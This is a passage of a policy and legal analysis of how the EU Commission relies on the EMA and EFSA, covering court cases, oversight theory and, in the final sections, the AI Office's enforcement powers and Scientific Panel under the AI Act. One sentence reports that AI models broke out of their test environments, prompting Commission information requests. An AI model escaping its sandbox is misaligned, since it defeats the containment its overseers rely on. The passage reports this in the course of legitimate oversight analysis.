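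The test applies when an institution disputes the science. If the Commission accepts the science but refuses authorisation for another lawful reason, as it did with Dextro Energy's glucose claims, it has no scientific finding to rebut.

### What the precautionary principle adds

The precautionary principle lets the EU institutions act on an uncertain risk. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a judgment on bacitracin zinc, the Court of First Instance held that the institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, and that they may not demand zero risk, because nobody can prove that an additive will never cause harm. The available data must adequately support the suspicion of a risk.

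Within those limits, the institutions decide how much risk society should accept. Suppose scientists estimated a 5% chance that a feed additive would make an important hospital antibiotic useless within 20 years. They could not determine from science alone whether 5% was too high. The court allows the institutions to consider how severe the harm would be, whether it might appear late and whether it would be reversible.

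These considerations helped the Council against Pfizer. The company argued that resistant bacteria caused infections only in patients with weak immune systems, and that newer antibiotics could treat them. The court replied that such patients needed particular protection and that the Council could try to keep as many antibiotics effective as possible. Resistance is also almost irreversible, so the Council might have acted too late if it had waited for proof.

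The precautionary principle mostly helps an institution that wants to be stricter than its scientists. If the Commission approves a pesticide despite a critical area of concern, the logic of the *Pfizer* judgment requires equally good scientific reasons, but the principle gives it no extra support. In theory, a lenient departure from the scientific opinion should therefore be harder to defend than a strict one, although this matters only if somebody can bring the case to court.

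### Artegodan: the Commission follows the experts and loses

In March 2000 the Commission followed its scientists' recommendation and ordered member states to withdraw their licences for a group of amphetamine-related appetite suppressants. The manufacturers challenged the order in court and won.

The drugs had been on sale for many years under national licences. In 1995 Germany asked the CHMP's predecessor to review them because it suspected they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, an often fatal form of high blood pressure in the lungs. In 1996 the committee recommended keeping them on the market but limiting prescriptions to obese patients for whom other weight-loss measures had failed, and to no more than three months. The committee knew that patients lost only 2 to 5 kilograms on average and regained the weight when they stopped taking the drugs.

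Belgium and Austria later asked for another review, after reports of heart valve disorders. The committee found no solid evidence that the appetite suppressants increased the risk of those disorders. In August 1999 it nevertheless recommended withdrawing them, because it now considered an obesity drug effective only if it produced significant weight loss that lasted at least a year. Four members dissented, saying that the licences should be suspended instead and calling for longer trials.

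In *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (26 November 2002), the Court of First Instance annulled the licence withdrawals, but only for the companies that had sued. Its first reason was that the Commission had no power to order them. The Commission had used a rule that covered licences granted under the EU's mutual recognition system, but national authorities had granted these licences on their own.

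The court added that the withdrawals would have been unlawful even if the Commission had had the power to make them. The committee had used the same data in 1999 as in 1996 and had changed only its criterion for success. The court held that a new criterion could not justify withdrawing a licence without new data, even if the medical community agreed on it. It also read the clinical guidelines the committee had cited and found that they did not contain the criterion in the form the committee had applied.

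This second reason is open to argument, because doctors can realise that they have been judging a treatment by the wrong standard without running a new trial. The Commission compared the appetite suppressants to streptomycin, which may still act against tuberculosis but has been replaced by other medicines. The court answered that a company has already proved its drug's benefits to obtain a licence, so during the licence period the authorities must produce solid evidence against the drug. They may rely on new data that raise serious doubts, even if the data do not settle the question. The court also made an exception for an authority that acknowledges in detail that its earlier assessment was wrong.

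The Commission appealed and lost again, but on narrower grounds. In *Commission v Artegodan & Ors* (2003), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, agreed that the Commission had lacked the power to withdraw the licences. The Commission's 1996 decision had changed only part of the information for doctors and had not turned national licences into EU ones. The court expressly left the Commission's other arguments undecided, so it did not rule on the lower court's view on new data. That view reappeared in a 2010 judgment on the company's claim for compensation, according to a summary on the legal database Lexploria.

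Under the 2002 judgment, even a favourable expert opinion cannot fully protect the Commission. The opinion does not bind the Commission, but any unlawfulness in it makes the resulting decision unlawful. Judges check whether the committee worked properly, whether its opinion is consistent and whether its reasons link the medical findings to the conclusion, but they do not replace its scientific assessment with their own. If the committee rejects the findings of a company's own experts on an important point, it must say why, and the court applies this duty particularly strictly when the science is uncertain.

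### Aloe: a ban based on an inconclusive opinion

The aloe vera leaf has a clear gel at its centre, surrounded by a yellow layer that contains hydroxyanthracene derivatives, which have a laxative effect. In 2016 the Commission asked EFSA whether these substances were safe in food and how much people could safely consume each day. EFSA answered in November 2017 that they should be regarded as capable of damaging DNA and causing cancer unless specific data showed otherwise, "although uncertainty persists". It could not recommend a safe daily intake.

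In March 2021, after the governments' committee had backed the draft, the Commission banned all aloe leaf preparations containing any of the substances. Aloe Vera of Europe, a Dutch company that sells drinks made from the inner gel, challenged the ban. On 13 November 2024 the General Court annulled it in *Aloe Vera of Europe v Commission*.

The law on adding substances to food allows a ban only if scientists have identified a harmful effect and adding the substance would either lead people to consume far more of it than in a normal diet or otherwise pose a potential risk. The Commission had banned aloe preparations containing any amount of the substances in question. The court found that the Commission had apparently assumed that no safe level existed because data on a safe intake were lacking. In its own regulation, the Commission had acknowledged that manufacturers could filter out all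 but traces of the substances.

The Commission's strongest argument was that EU rules set no safe threshold for substances that damage DNA, since manufacturers may not deliberately add them to food. The court did not resolve the scientific question behind this argument. The outcome depended largely on its choice to treat the case as one about the conditions in the law.

The choice mattered because judges apply different standards to science and to law. On a complex scientific question, the company must show that the Commission's assessment is implausible. The judges also check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. They decide for themselves what the law means and whether its conditions are met. The Commission lost the *Orphacol* case in a similar way, over its reading of the legal conditions for approval.

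The Commission can still act on inconclusive advice after the aloe ruling. When harm is possible but uncertainty remains, the same food law lets it take the milder step of placing the substance under EU scrutiny while companies and scientists collect more data. The company did not ask the judges to rule separately on the precautionary principle, so the judgment has limited reach beyond this law. Agence Europe's *General Court annuls certain restrictions imposed by European Commission on hydroxyanthracene derivatives* reports that the court also annulled other provisions of the regulation that day in two related cases.

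### Experts with a stake in a rival drug

Two cases about rejected medicines depended on who had given the advice. In the first, the General Court in 2020 annulled the Commission's 2018 refusal to authorise PharmaMar's cancer drug, Aplidin, because two of the experts worked for a university hospital. The court treated the hospital as a pharmaceutical company under the EMA's conflict-of-interest rules because it controlled a cell therapy centre that met the definition of such a company.

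Germany and Estonia appealed. In June 2023 the Court of Justice (2023) set the judgment aside and sent the case back to the General Court. It held that controlling one such centre did not make the whole hospital a pharmaceutical company. It also warned that excluding everyone who worked at such hospitals could leave the EMA short of specialists, especially in rare diseases.

The Court of Justice took a stricter line in March 2024, in a case about experts' work for industry. The French company D & A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The CHMP advised against it in October 2019 and again in April 2020, after consulting a specially convened group of experts, and the Commission refused to authorise the drug that July. The company complained that two members of the group were not impartial.

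The Court of Justice's judgment in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024) sets out the EMA rules in force at the time. An expert who advised a company on one medicine had to stay out of procedures about that medicine, but could still sit on a panel that assessed others. Extra restrictions for rival products applied only to chairs, rapporteurs and others in leading roles. An ordinary panel member could therefore help to assess a medicine that might compete with one he or she was being paid to develop.

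The Court of Justice overturned the General Court's dismissal of D & A Pharma's case and annulled the Commission's refusal. Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that an overlap between an expert's roles can be enough to compromise impartiality, however the expert behaves. The Court of Justice's press release on the case, *Autorisation de mise sur le marché de médicaments* (2024), says the EMA may not avoid its duty by requiring the company to prove bias. Such proof would be very hard to find because panels deliberate in private.

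The ruling affected other medicines within days. On 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment, the EMA's neurology panel had met to discuss the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi. By 22 March the agency had annulled the panel's advice because of possible conflicts of interest, as Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reported.

The Commission also gave up its defence of the Aplidin refusal. MedPath's *European Commission to Cover PharmaMar's Costs in Plitidepsin Case Against EMA* reports that the Commission acknowledged that one of the experts had been a chief investigator for XNK Therapeutics, which was developing a rival product. The General Court closed the case because no refusal was left for it to review, and ordered the Commission to pay PharmaMar's costs.

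Stricter rules on impartiality would make panels easier to defend in court but may leave them with less expertise. The legal information service Lexis+ expects difficulties with rare diseases in particular, since most of the few qualified experts also advise drug companies or run their trials.

### Who can go to court

A company can easily challenge the refusal of its own product, because the Commission addresses the decision to it. It can sometimes challenge a general ban as well. In the *Alpharma* case, the court let the manufacturer sue because the ban had halted its pending application for a new authorisation. Since 2009 the EU treaties have also made it easier to challenge some general rules that take effect without further measures.

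Patients and consumers find it much harder to challenge a decision. If it is addressed to somebody else, they must normally show that it affects them directly and individually, in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A patient who fears a new drug's side effects is in the same position as every other patient who might take it. Patients can try to raise the issue in a national court, which may ask the Court of Justice whether the EU decision is valid, but they first need a suitable national dispute.

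Governments can challenge an authorisation in court without showing any personal interest, which allowed Hungary to get the authorisation of the Amflora potato overturned. Environmental groups can ask the Commission to review certain decisions under environmental law and can sue if it refuses.

Three such groups, PAN Europe, Pollinis and Aurelia Stiftung, used this route to challenge repeated extensions of pesticide approvals. On 19 November 2025 the General Court ruled that an extension is provisional and exceptional, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court rules against automatic extension of approvals for active substances*. One of the substances, boscalid, was on its fifth extension. The case concerned extensions, not the rejection of a completed EFSA opinion, so it did not alter the *Pfizer* test. The ruling could still make it harder for the Commission to keep an old pesticide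 on the market by postponing a new decision.

A company usually cannot challenge a scientific opinion directly, only through the Commission decision that follows it. When D & A Pharma sued both the Commission and the EMA, the General Court held the case against the EMA inadmissible because the refusal was the Commission's act. The court still examined the EMA's procedure, since the Commission had relied on it. A company that withdraws its application before the Commission decides therefore loses the chance to challenge the opinion.

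### Do these rules favour approval?

The rules on who can sue give the Commission a reason to prefer approval. It is much more likely to be sued for refusing a medicine than for approving one, because the company it refuses has a clear right to sue and may have the money and lawyers to do so. Conflicts of interest raise the same problem, since an expert with ties to the applicant could make an opinion too favourable, and the company that benefits would have no reason to complain.

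The record on medicines does not show that fear of lawsuits has led the Commission to approve drugs against scientific advice. In its two known outright reversals, Omnitrop and Orphacol, it refused medicines that the scientists had recommended. It is not known to have approved any new medicine against the CHMP's final opinion. If fear of lawsuits strongly influenced its decisions, one would expect at least a few such approvals.

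One reason may be that winning in court often gains a company little. Annulling a refusal does not grant a licence. The manufacturers of the appetite suppressants accepted that, if they won because the Commission had lacked the power to act, they would still need favourable decisions from national authorities before resuming sales. Compensation is also uncertain. *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* (Salvatore, 2017) discusses Artegodan's later claim for damages, in which the unlawful withdrawal alone did not entitle the company to payment. Officials also have reason to fear the political consequences of approving a harmful product.

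Lawsuits seem to have had more influence on which opinions the scientists must revisit. The Commission is known to have sent back an opinion on a medicine in six cases. In four of them, the scientists had first advised against the product. Two of those four, Aplidin and Translarna, followed disputes over experts' impartiality.

The claim is more plausible for pesticides, where the Commission has approved substances despite EFSA's concerns. A manufacturer could have sued over a refusal, while campaigners who objected to the approvals complained to the European Ombudsman, whose findings are not binding. But the Commission's wider discretion over pesticides could also explain the approvals.

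## Why does the Commission follow one agency more closely than the other?

The Commission follows the EMA more closely than EFSA mainly because medicines law gives it fewer reasons to disagree, and because national regulators settle most of their differences inside the EMA's own committee. Food law lets the Commission consider factors other than the science, and EFSA's experts do not represent national regulators, so governments often object only after EFSA publishes its opinion. The Commission lacks the scientists to check either agency's work, which helps explain why it usually defers to experts, but not why it defers more to the EMA.

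### How an advisory agency came to dominate

Gehring and Krapohl ask why the EMA, which formally only gives advice, in practice determines which medicines the Commission authorises. They attribute this partly to the order of the procedure. Companies apply directly to the EMA, so the Commission cannot bypass it, whereas it could largely choose when to consult older EU advisory committees. The EMA also gives its opinion before the Commission decides, so anyone who wants a different result has to argue against a finished assessment.

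Most members of the CHMP come from national regulators, so a health ministry that disputed the science would often have to contradict its own experts. Gehring and Krapohl therefore doubt that a committee of independent scientists would have made the EMA stronger. Such scientists might have relied on institutes that drug companies help to fund, and governments would probably have checked their opinions more closely.

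The law also limits the grounds for objecting to a medicine to quality, safety and efficacy, so a government cannot openly object that it is expensive or competes with a domestic product. A company can challenge a refusal in court, where judges apply the same criteria. Gehring and Krapohl thought it hardly conceivable that the Commission could reject a sound opinion without the courts eventually stopping it. The *Orphacol* case later supported their view, although patients and the company waited almost three years.

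The EMA's position is also stronger because the Commission has no scientific panels of its own. Permanand and Vos say that the Commission often depends on the EU agencies, and that the inquiries into BSE had found the Commission short of expertise on highly technical questions.

The history of medicines approval supports this account. Under mutual recognition, governments routinely objected to one another's approvals. They almost stopped objecting once the central procedure began in 1995. They still had an interest in protecting domestic industry, so the new rules probably caused much of the change.

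### Oversight that waits for a complaint

Gehring and Krapohl borrow a distinction that the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz drew in the 1980s between "police patrol" oversight, where the overseer routinely inspects an agency's work, and "fire alarm" oversight, where the overseer waits until somebody complains. The medicines procedure is formally a police patrol, since the Commission and every government can examine every draft. But they lack the scientists to do so, and they usually act only if a disappointed company or an outvoted committee member alerts them.

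On this account, oversight can work even when nobody uses it, because the EMA's experts know that a weak opinion could trigger it and so have a reason to write convincing ones. They also publish detailed guidance on the evidence they expect. By June 2003 the committee had 146 guidelines in force and 24 further papers on questions where the science was uncertain. The guidance is not legally binding, but a company could cite it in court, so the committee needs a good reason to depart from it.

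The known disputes over medicines only partly fit the fire-alarm account. National regulators split over hydroxyethyl starch, which brought the matter to the Commission, and PharmaMar's lawsuit reopened the case of Aplidin. But the CHMP backed Orphacol unanimously, so there was no disappointed applicant or outvoted member to complain. The Commission still objected to the company's legal route to approval, as it had with Omnitrop. It appears to check legal questions on its own initiative, since its own lawyers can assess them, but to question the science only when others raise a dispute.

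A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the opinions are good, because patients can rarely challenge a lenient approval. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models officials who want to serve the public but also want to avoid criticism, so they make inefficient decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their mistakes out of public view. If the EMA's experts behaved this way, there would be few complaints even if their opinions were poor.

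Governments, campaigners and the European Parliament object to almost every GM food product, yet the Commission usually authorises them anyway. Objections therefore lead the Commission to depart from the agency's scientific opinion only if it also believes that it has a lawful reason to do so.

### Why EFSA has less support from governments

Krapohl (2004), in *Credible Commitment in Non-Independent Regulatory Agencies*, compared the EMA and EFSA as agencies without formal independence. The comparison concerned credible commitment, meaning a believable promise to pursue a long-term goal. Demortain (2008), in *Institutional Polymorphism*, cites the 2004 paper for the finding that the agencies differ in how well they secure commitments from member states and in how much authority their assessments carry. Krapohl (2008), in *Risk Regulation in the Single Market*, extended the comparison to the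 wider systems for medicines and food. Its chapter titles describe the medicines system as "a strong regulatory network" and the food agency as "a weak supranational agency".

Demortain used 24 interviews with Commission officials, national regulators, scientists, lobbyists and members of the European Parliament to look for the origins of the difference. The Commission had cited the EMA as a successful model when it proposed a food agency. As part of a think tank's plan, a group of experts from companies including Coca-Cola and Unilever wanted to go further and let the new agency prepare or issue approvals. The Commission rejected this, citing the *Meroni* doctrine.

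Three senior scientists who advised the Commission in 1999 also opposed copying the EMA. They did not want governments to appoint the experts, and they wanted to keep risk assessment apart from risk management. Many people involved in food policy thought food raised questions of culture, values and economic interest that scientists had no authority to settle. In medicines, by contrast, medical experts already weighed risks, benefits and some social considerations together. After BSE, a panel of national representatives was politically unacceptable for food.

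The reform that protected EFSA's scientists from governments therefore also deprived them of government support. Chatzopoulou, Eriksson and Eriksson (2020) argue in *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* that national experts resolve their scientific differences within the EMA's committees before the agency issues an opinion. For food, all the member states first meet as a group in the standing committee, after EFSA has completed its opinion. The article mistakenly states that medicines have no member-state committee stage, but the member states deadlocked over Leqembi at that stage. Its point about timing still holds, because such deadlocks are very rare for medicines.

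Chatzopoulou and colleagues recommend that EFSA adopt some of the EMA's structures. Regulation 2019/1381 moved slightly in that direction by giving every member state a seat on EFSA's management board and encouraging governments to put forward experts, but it did not turn the scientific panels into committees of national regulators.

Even that change might not have ended the disputes. As Chatzopoulou and colleagues acknowledge, people accept genetic modification more readily in medicine than in food, and no committee structure would change this. Governments also object to GM crops for reasons that have little to do with EFSA's findings. If they appointed the panels, they might have the same argument earlier and present it as a scientific one.

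Variation within food also limits how much agency design can explain. EFSA has the same basic structure whether it assesses a GM soybean, a health claim or a pesticide, yet the Commission follows its advice far more consistently on GM food than on pesticides. The law and politics of each product must account for much of this difference.

### Independent experts without equal influence

The available evidence suggests that EFSA's weaker influence is not due to its scientists being less independent. For *Driven by Expertise and Insulation?*, Ossege (2015) interviewed 39 agency staff, committee members, Commission officials and representatives of industry and campaign groups about the EMA, EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency. Ossege classified their answers as showing high, medium or low autonomy, and compared them with annual reports and outside evaluations.

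All but one of the 39 people thought that the agencies reached their scientific conclusions free from outside influence. The one who disagreed saw industry influence in EFSA's work on GM products. Two others worried that the chemicals agency was too close to industry, though they could not show that this had changed its conclusions. These are perceptions, and people who work for an agency may overrate its independence, but the EMA and EFSA were seen as about equally independent.

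Ossege distinguishes autonomy, whether experts reach their own conclusions, from influence, whether decision-makers follow those conclusions. EFSA has considerable autonomy but less influence. Its limited influence may even help to preserve its autonomy, since lobbyists who expect the Commission or governments to decide a matter have less reason to pressure the scientists.

The agencies protect their autonomy from Commission officials and from companies in different ways. Officials attend the scientific committees as observers, but interviewees said the officials took no active part in the discussions. Companies are harder to keep at a distance because they often know more about their products than the agency does. The agencies rely on strict procedures to protect their autonomy from companies, and can tighten those procedures over time.

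Strict procedures have drawbacks. One applicant claimed that water prevents dehydration and named water loss in tissues as the risk factor. EFSA rejected the claim because it considered this water loss a measure of dehydration itself. The decision was legally consistent but did little for consumers. Complex rules are also harder for small companies and campaign groups than for large firms. Gehring and Krapohl present the EMA's rules mainly as a way to discipline its experts, but Ossege's interviews show that rules can also keep outsiders at a distance.

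### Four explanations for a low rate of divergence

Available counts suggest that the Commission has departed from fewer than 1% of the EMA's opinions on new medicines. One explanation may be that the agency's experts are nearly always right. In a 2001 survey for the Commission, cited by Gehring and Krapohl, over 90% of applicant companies and all the national regulators were satisfied with the central procedure, and doctors and patients were only slightly less positive. The survey does not show that the opinions were accurate, however, since companies may like a procedure because it is quick and predictable.

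Later evidence favoured the EMA's original advice on hydroxyethyl starch, but favoured the Commission's ban on bisphenol A in baby bottles over EFSA's more relaxed view. These known departures from agency advice do not settle the question, because two cases are weak evidence about the many opinions that the Commission accepted.

The Commission may also follow the experts because it cannot tell when they are wrong. An EMA interviewee told Ossege that the Commission "completely lacks the potential and scientific foundation" to challenge an opinion. An interviewee from the chemicals agency said that the Commission had created agencies to handle such questions and needed only enough expertise to understand the answers.

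In 2010, responsibility for the EMA passed from the Commission's industry department to its health department, which supervised the agency more closely. Seven of the eight known departures on medicines came after the change, as one would expect if weak supervision had kept the number down. But this is only rough evidence. Ossege, drawing on another study, concludes that the health department's extra influence appears limited to legal matters. Several of the later disputes also followed court cases, and researchers may find recent departures more easily than old ones.

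Many disagreements may end before the Commission receives an opinion. Ossege calculates from EMA figures that between 2009 and 2011, companies withdrew about 14.5% of new applications before an opinion, while another 5.5% received a negative one. Withdrawals made up nearly three-quarters of the applications that failed at this stage. Pennings and colleagues found a similar pattern for 2021–2025. If the companies that withdrew had been rejected instead, they might have asked the Commission for another review.

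The Commission accepts nearly all favourable opinions, which withdrawals cannot explain. Agreement inside the CHMP matters more here. Gehring and Krapohl take the committee's usual consensus as a sign that members actually agree, since a majority pursuing national interests could outvote the rest. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because members who meet every month may also concede on one medicine in the hope of support on another, and outsiders would see the same consensus.

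Finally, disagreement may lead to a delayed decision. For example, the chemicals agency's experts placed gallium arsenide, a material used in microelectronics, in a stricter carcinogen category than the original proposal had suggested. Industry complained that it would have responded differently to the consultation if it had known this, and the Commission asked for a new assessment. The experts lowered the classification by only one step, which left similarly burdensome rules in place, and the decision was still pending when Ossege wrote. A committee member described industry's strategy as "re-opening decision-making or keeping it open".

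Delay is more likely to hide disputes over food than over medicines. The Commission has never decided whether farmers may grow maize 1507, and it has left many health claims about plant ingredients unresolved for over a decade. It decides on most medicines within about two months of the agency's opinion, which leaves little room for hidden disputes, although the decisions on Orphacol and Translarna took much longer.

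The four explanations are compatible, and each could be true of a different group of products. The table lists evidence that would help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The experts are right | Other scientists reach the same conclusions from the same files | Other scientists often disagree, or the Commission's departures turn out better than the advice |
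| The Commission cannot check them | It departs more often when it gains scientific staff | Extra staff make no difference |
| Disagreement ends before the opinion | Committee records show bargaining, and companies withdraw when a refusal is likely | Members agree from the start, and withdrawals have other causes |
| Disagreement becomes delay | Decisions take longest where the Commission or governments had doubts | Undisputed products wait just as long |

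The most informative test would be to have outside scientists assess a random sample of files without seeing the agency's opinion. Frequent disagreement would show how much the Commission accepts on trust, though it would not prove the agency wrong. The new medicines law will provide an easier test by stopping companies from withdrawing applications after the CHMP has voted. If the Commission then departs from the committee's opinions more often, that would suggest late withdrawals had been hiding disputes, unless companies respond by withdrawing before the vote.

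### Does a verdict of "safe" leave anything to decide?

A 2015 legal article, *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal*, argues that the Commission merely rubber-stamps EFSA's opinions on GM products. If EFSA finds a product safe, the Commission seems to have no risk left to manage, and if EFSA finds it unsafe, hardly any politician would approve it. EFSA's scientists therefore in effect make the decision, although the law gives it to the Commission.

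The article also objects that a finding of safety involves judgements that are not purely scientific. When EFSA considers whether antibiotic-resistance genes might pass from a GM plant to bacteria, it cannot give the Commission a percentage, so it describes the transfer as likely or unlikely. To do that, it has to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate. Experts can also draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, reversed its view of a weedkiller after six years on the basis of the same mouse study.

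According to the article, the Commission's reading of the law puts two court rulings in conflict. Under *Pfizer*, the Commission can reject an EFSA opinion only if it has scientific evidence as good as EFSA's. But EFSA has to gather all the relevant evidence, so the Commission has no other evidence. If the Commission must therefore always agree, EFSA holds the kind of discretionary power that *Meroni* forbids.

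The article proposes that the Commission use the other legitimate factors listed in food law. The Commission could accept that a GM crop is safe and still refuse it because of its effect on existing farming practices or the cost of keeping it apart from ordinary crops. The General Court accepted similar reasoning a year later, when it let the Commission refuse Dextro Energy's accurate claims about glucose. That case arose under a different regulation, but it suggests that the Commission has more freedom over GM food than it has chosen to use.

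The same criticism applies to medicines, perhaps with more force. To recommend Leqembi, the CHMP had to judge whether slightly slower decline was worth a risk of bleeding in the brain. Patients with the same facts could reasonably disagree about that. The Commission thus defers more to the agency whose opinions contain the larger value judgements. But legislators told the EMA to weigh benefits against risks, whereas they asked EFSA to assess risks and left the weighing to others.

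### The case for shielding the experts

Defenders of the system reply that leaving the decision-maker little to decide can be an advantage. Gehring and Krapohl compare the political pressure to approve a particular medicine to the pressure a government faces in a kidnapping. The government may want a firm policy against negotiating, because giving in encourages more kidnappings, but it will be tempted to negotiate once particular lives are at stake. A government that leaves decisions on medicines to experts who do not face such pressure makes its promise of strict standards more credible.

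Majone (2000) thought the Commission was becoming more political, partly because of its closer ties to the European Parliament, and wanted to give more power to independent agencies that worked with networks of national regulators. On this view, close control of the experts would defeat the purpose of making the agencies independent.

Gilardi (2007) points out that delegation makes a policy more credible only if those who delegate cannot influence the agent's decisions. The EU agencies only partly meet this condition. The Commission can return a medicines opinion, and the new law will make this easier. Gehring and Krapohl argue that narrow criteria and the courts restrain the Commission enough to substitute for formal independence. Their argument is more convincing for medicines than for food, where the criteria are much wider.

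Governments may not have had credibility in mind when they created the agencies. Christensen and Nielsen (2010) found the credibility argument in the Commission's strategy, but little evidence that member states had accepted it. The more legal authority an agency received, the less formal autonomy governments gave it. Kelemen, in *The Politics of Eurocratic Structure*, also doubts that practical needs explain the agencies, since governments could have given the Commission more staff and powers instead. These findings weaken the credibility theory as an explanation of why the agencies were created, though an arrangement can make promises credible even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

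The reply also assumes that legislators have settled what the experts should protect. They have largely done so for medicines. For GM food, they deliberately left the Commission to consider farming, the environment and other matters that EFSA does not assess. If the Commission never uses that freedom, it is avoiding a choice that the law assigned to it, rather than keeping a long-term promise. *Commission's GM Review and Reform Proposal* proposes amending the law to state that the Commission may depart from EFSA's advice and to give more weight to its duty to consider the other factors. The public could then see and contest the value judgements, but so could every company and government with an interest in the result.

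## What can the AI Office decide, and what can its experts and testers do?

The AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose AI model, test the model, and prepare Commission decisions to restrict or withdraw it, or to fine its provider. Companies do not need the Office's approval to release a model. Outside experts can warn the Office about a model or test one on its behalf, but they cannot make the Office act. By early December 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that broke out of their test environments, but had not announced an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

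### A regulator with no approval to give

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) describes how the member states and the Commission share enforcement. Under *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, and must entrust this work to the AI Office.

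The AI Office is part of the Commission, unlike the EMA and EFSA, so the same officials can investigate a model and draft the decision about it. Under the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model, but only the Commission as a whole can impose fines or restrictions. Member states' governments do not vote on these decisions. The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states are represented, before it evaluates a model, but the board has no veto.

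A company can release a new model in the EU without waiting for permission. It must have documented the model and adopted a copyright policy. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The AI Office can check whether the company has done all this.

The Commission has one emergency power that resembles a veto. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the Commission must find that the company appears to have broken the Act. It therefore could not use this power against a dangerous model if the company seemed to have followed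 the rules.

### Which models pose systemic risk

Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk that the capabilities of the most advanced models could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication).

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token (a word or part of a word in the training data) for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

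Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools, according to a Commission question-and-answer page. The threshold measures only the computing power that went into a model, so the heavier duties would not apply to a small but unusually capable model unless the Commission designated it.

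### From a question to a fine

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. A request under *Article 91* of the AI Act must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a less formal "structured dialogue" with the company.

If the answers are insufficient to judge whether the company is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, the Commission can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see which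 tests the evaluators run.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a company meet its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, so on its wording the Commission could take a model off the market without testing it first. A court would still ask whether such a drastic step was proportionate.

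Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. It can also fine a company for refusing access to a model, according to *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, Prighter's copy of the law. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with business secrets removed, but has no right to see the Scientific Panel's internal documents, even if the panel first raised the concern. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any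 time spent in court.

*Article 101* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Companies can also challenge the Commission's other decisions under the Act in the EU courts, according to *Recital 169* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's introductory text.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and the procedural rules on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. For models that were on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay does not apply to the most recent models, which are also the most capable.

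### The Scientific Panel

The European Commission appointed the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most work in academia. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and allows no more than three from each of these countries. The Commission's published list includes 11 people from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the American policy researcher Miles Brundage.

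Members may not work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish a declaration of interests that includes the relevant interests of close family members. The regulation does not exclude former employees of AI companies, such as Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. A stricter rule would have kept out some of the people who know best how these companies test their models.

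The panel is more independent of the companies than of the Commission. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and chooses which members work on each task. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members who prepare a warning on their own initiative are not paid for it.

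The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain documents from a company. The request must come through the rapporteur for the task and have the support of at least a third of the panel's members (20 of 60). The rapporteur must show that the panel cannot do the task without the documents and is asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office has two weeks to decide. It takes the company's trade secrets into account and must give reasons if it refuses.

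If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two, may see the documents. This protects trade secrets, but if the documents pointed to a serious danger, the other 57 members would have to vote on a formal warning without having read them.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

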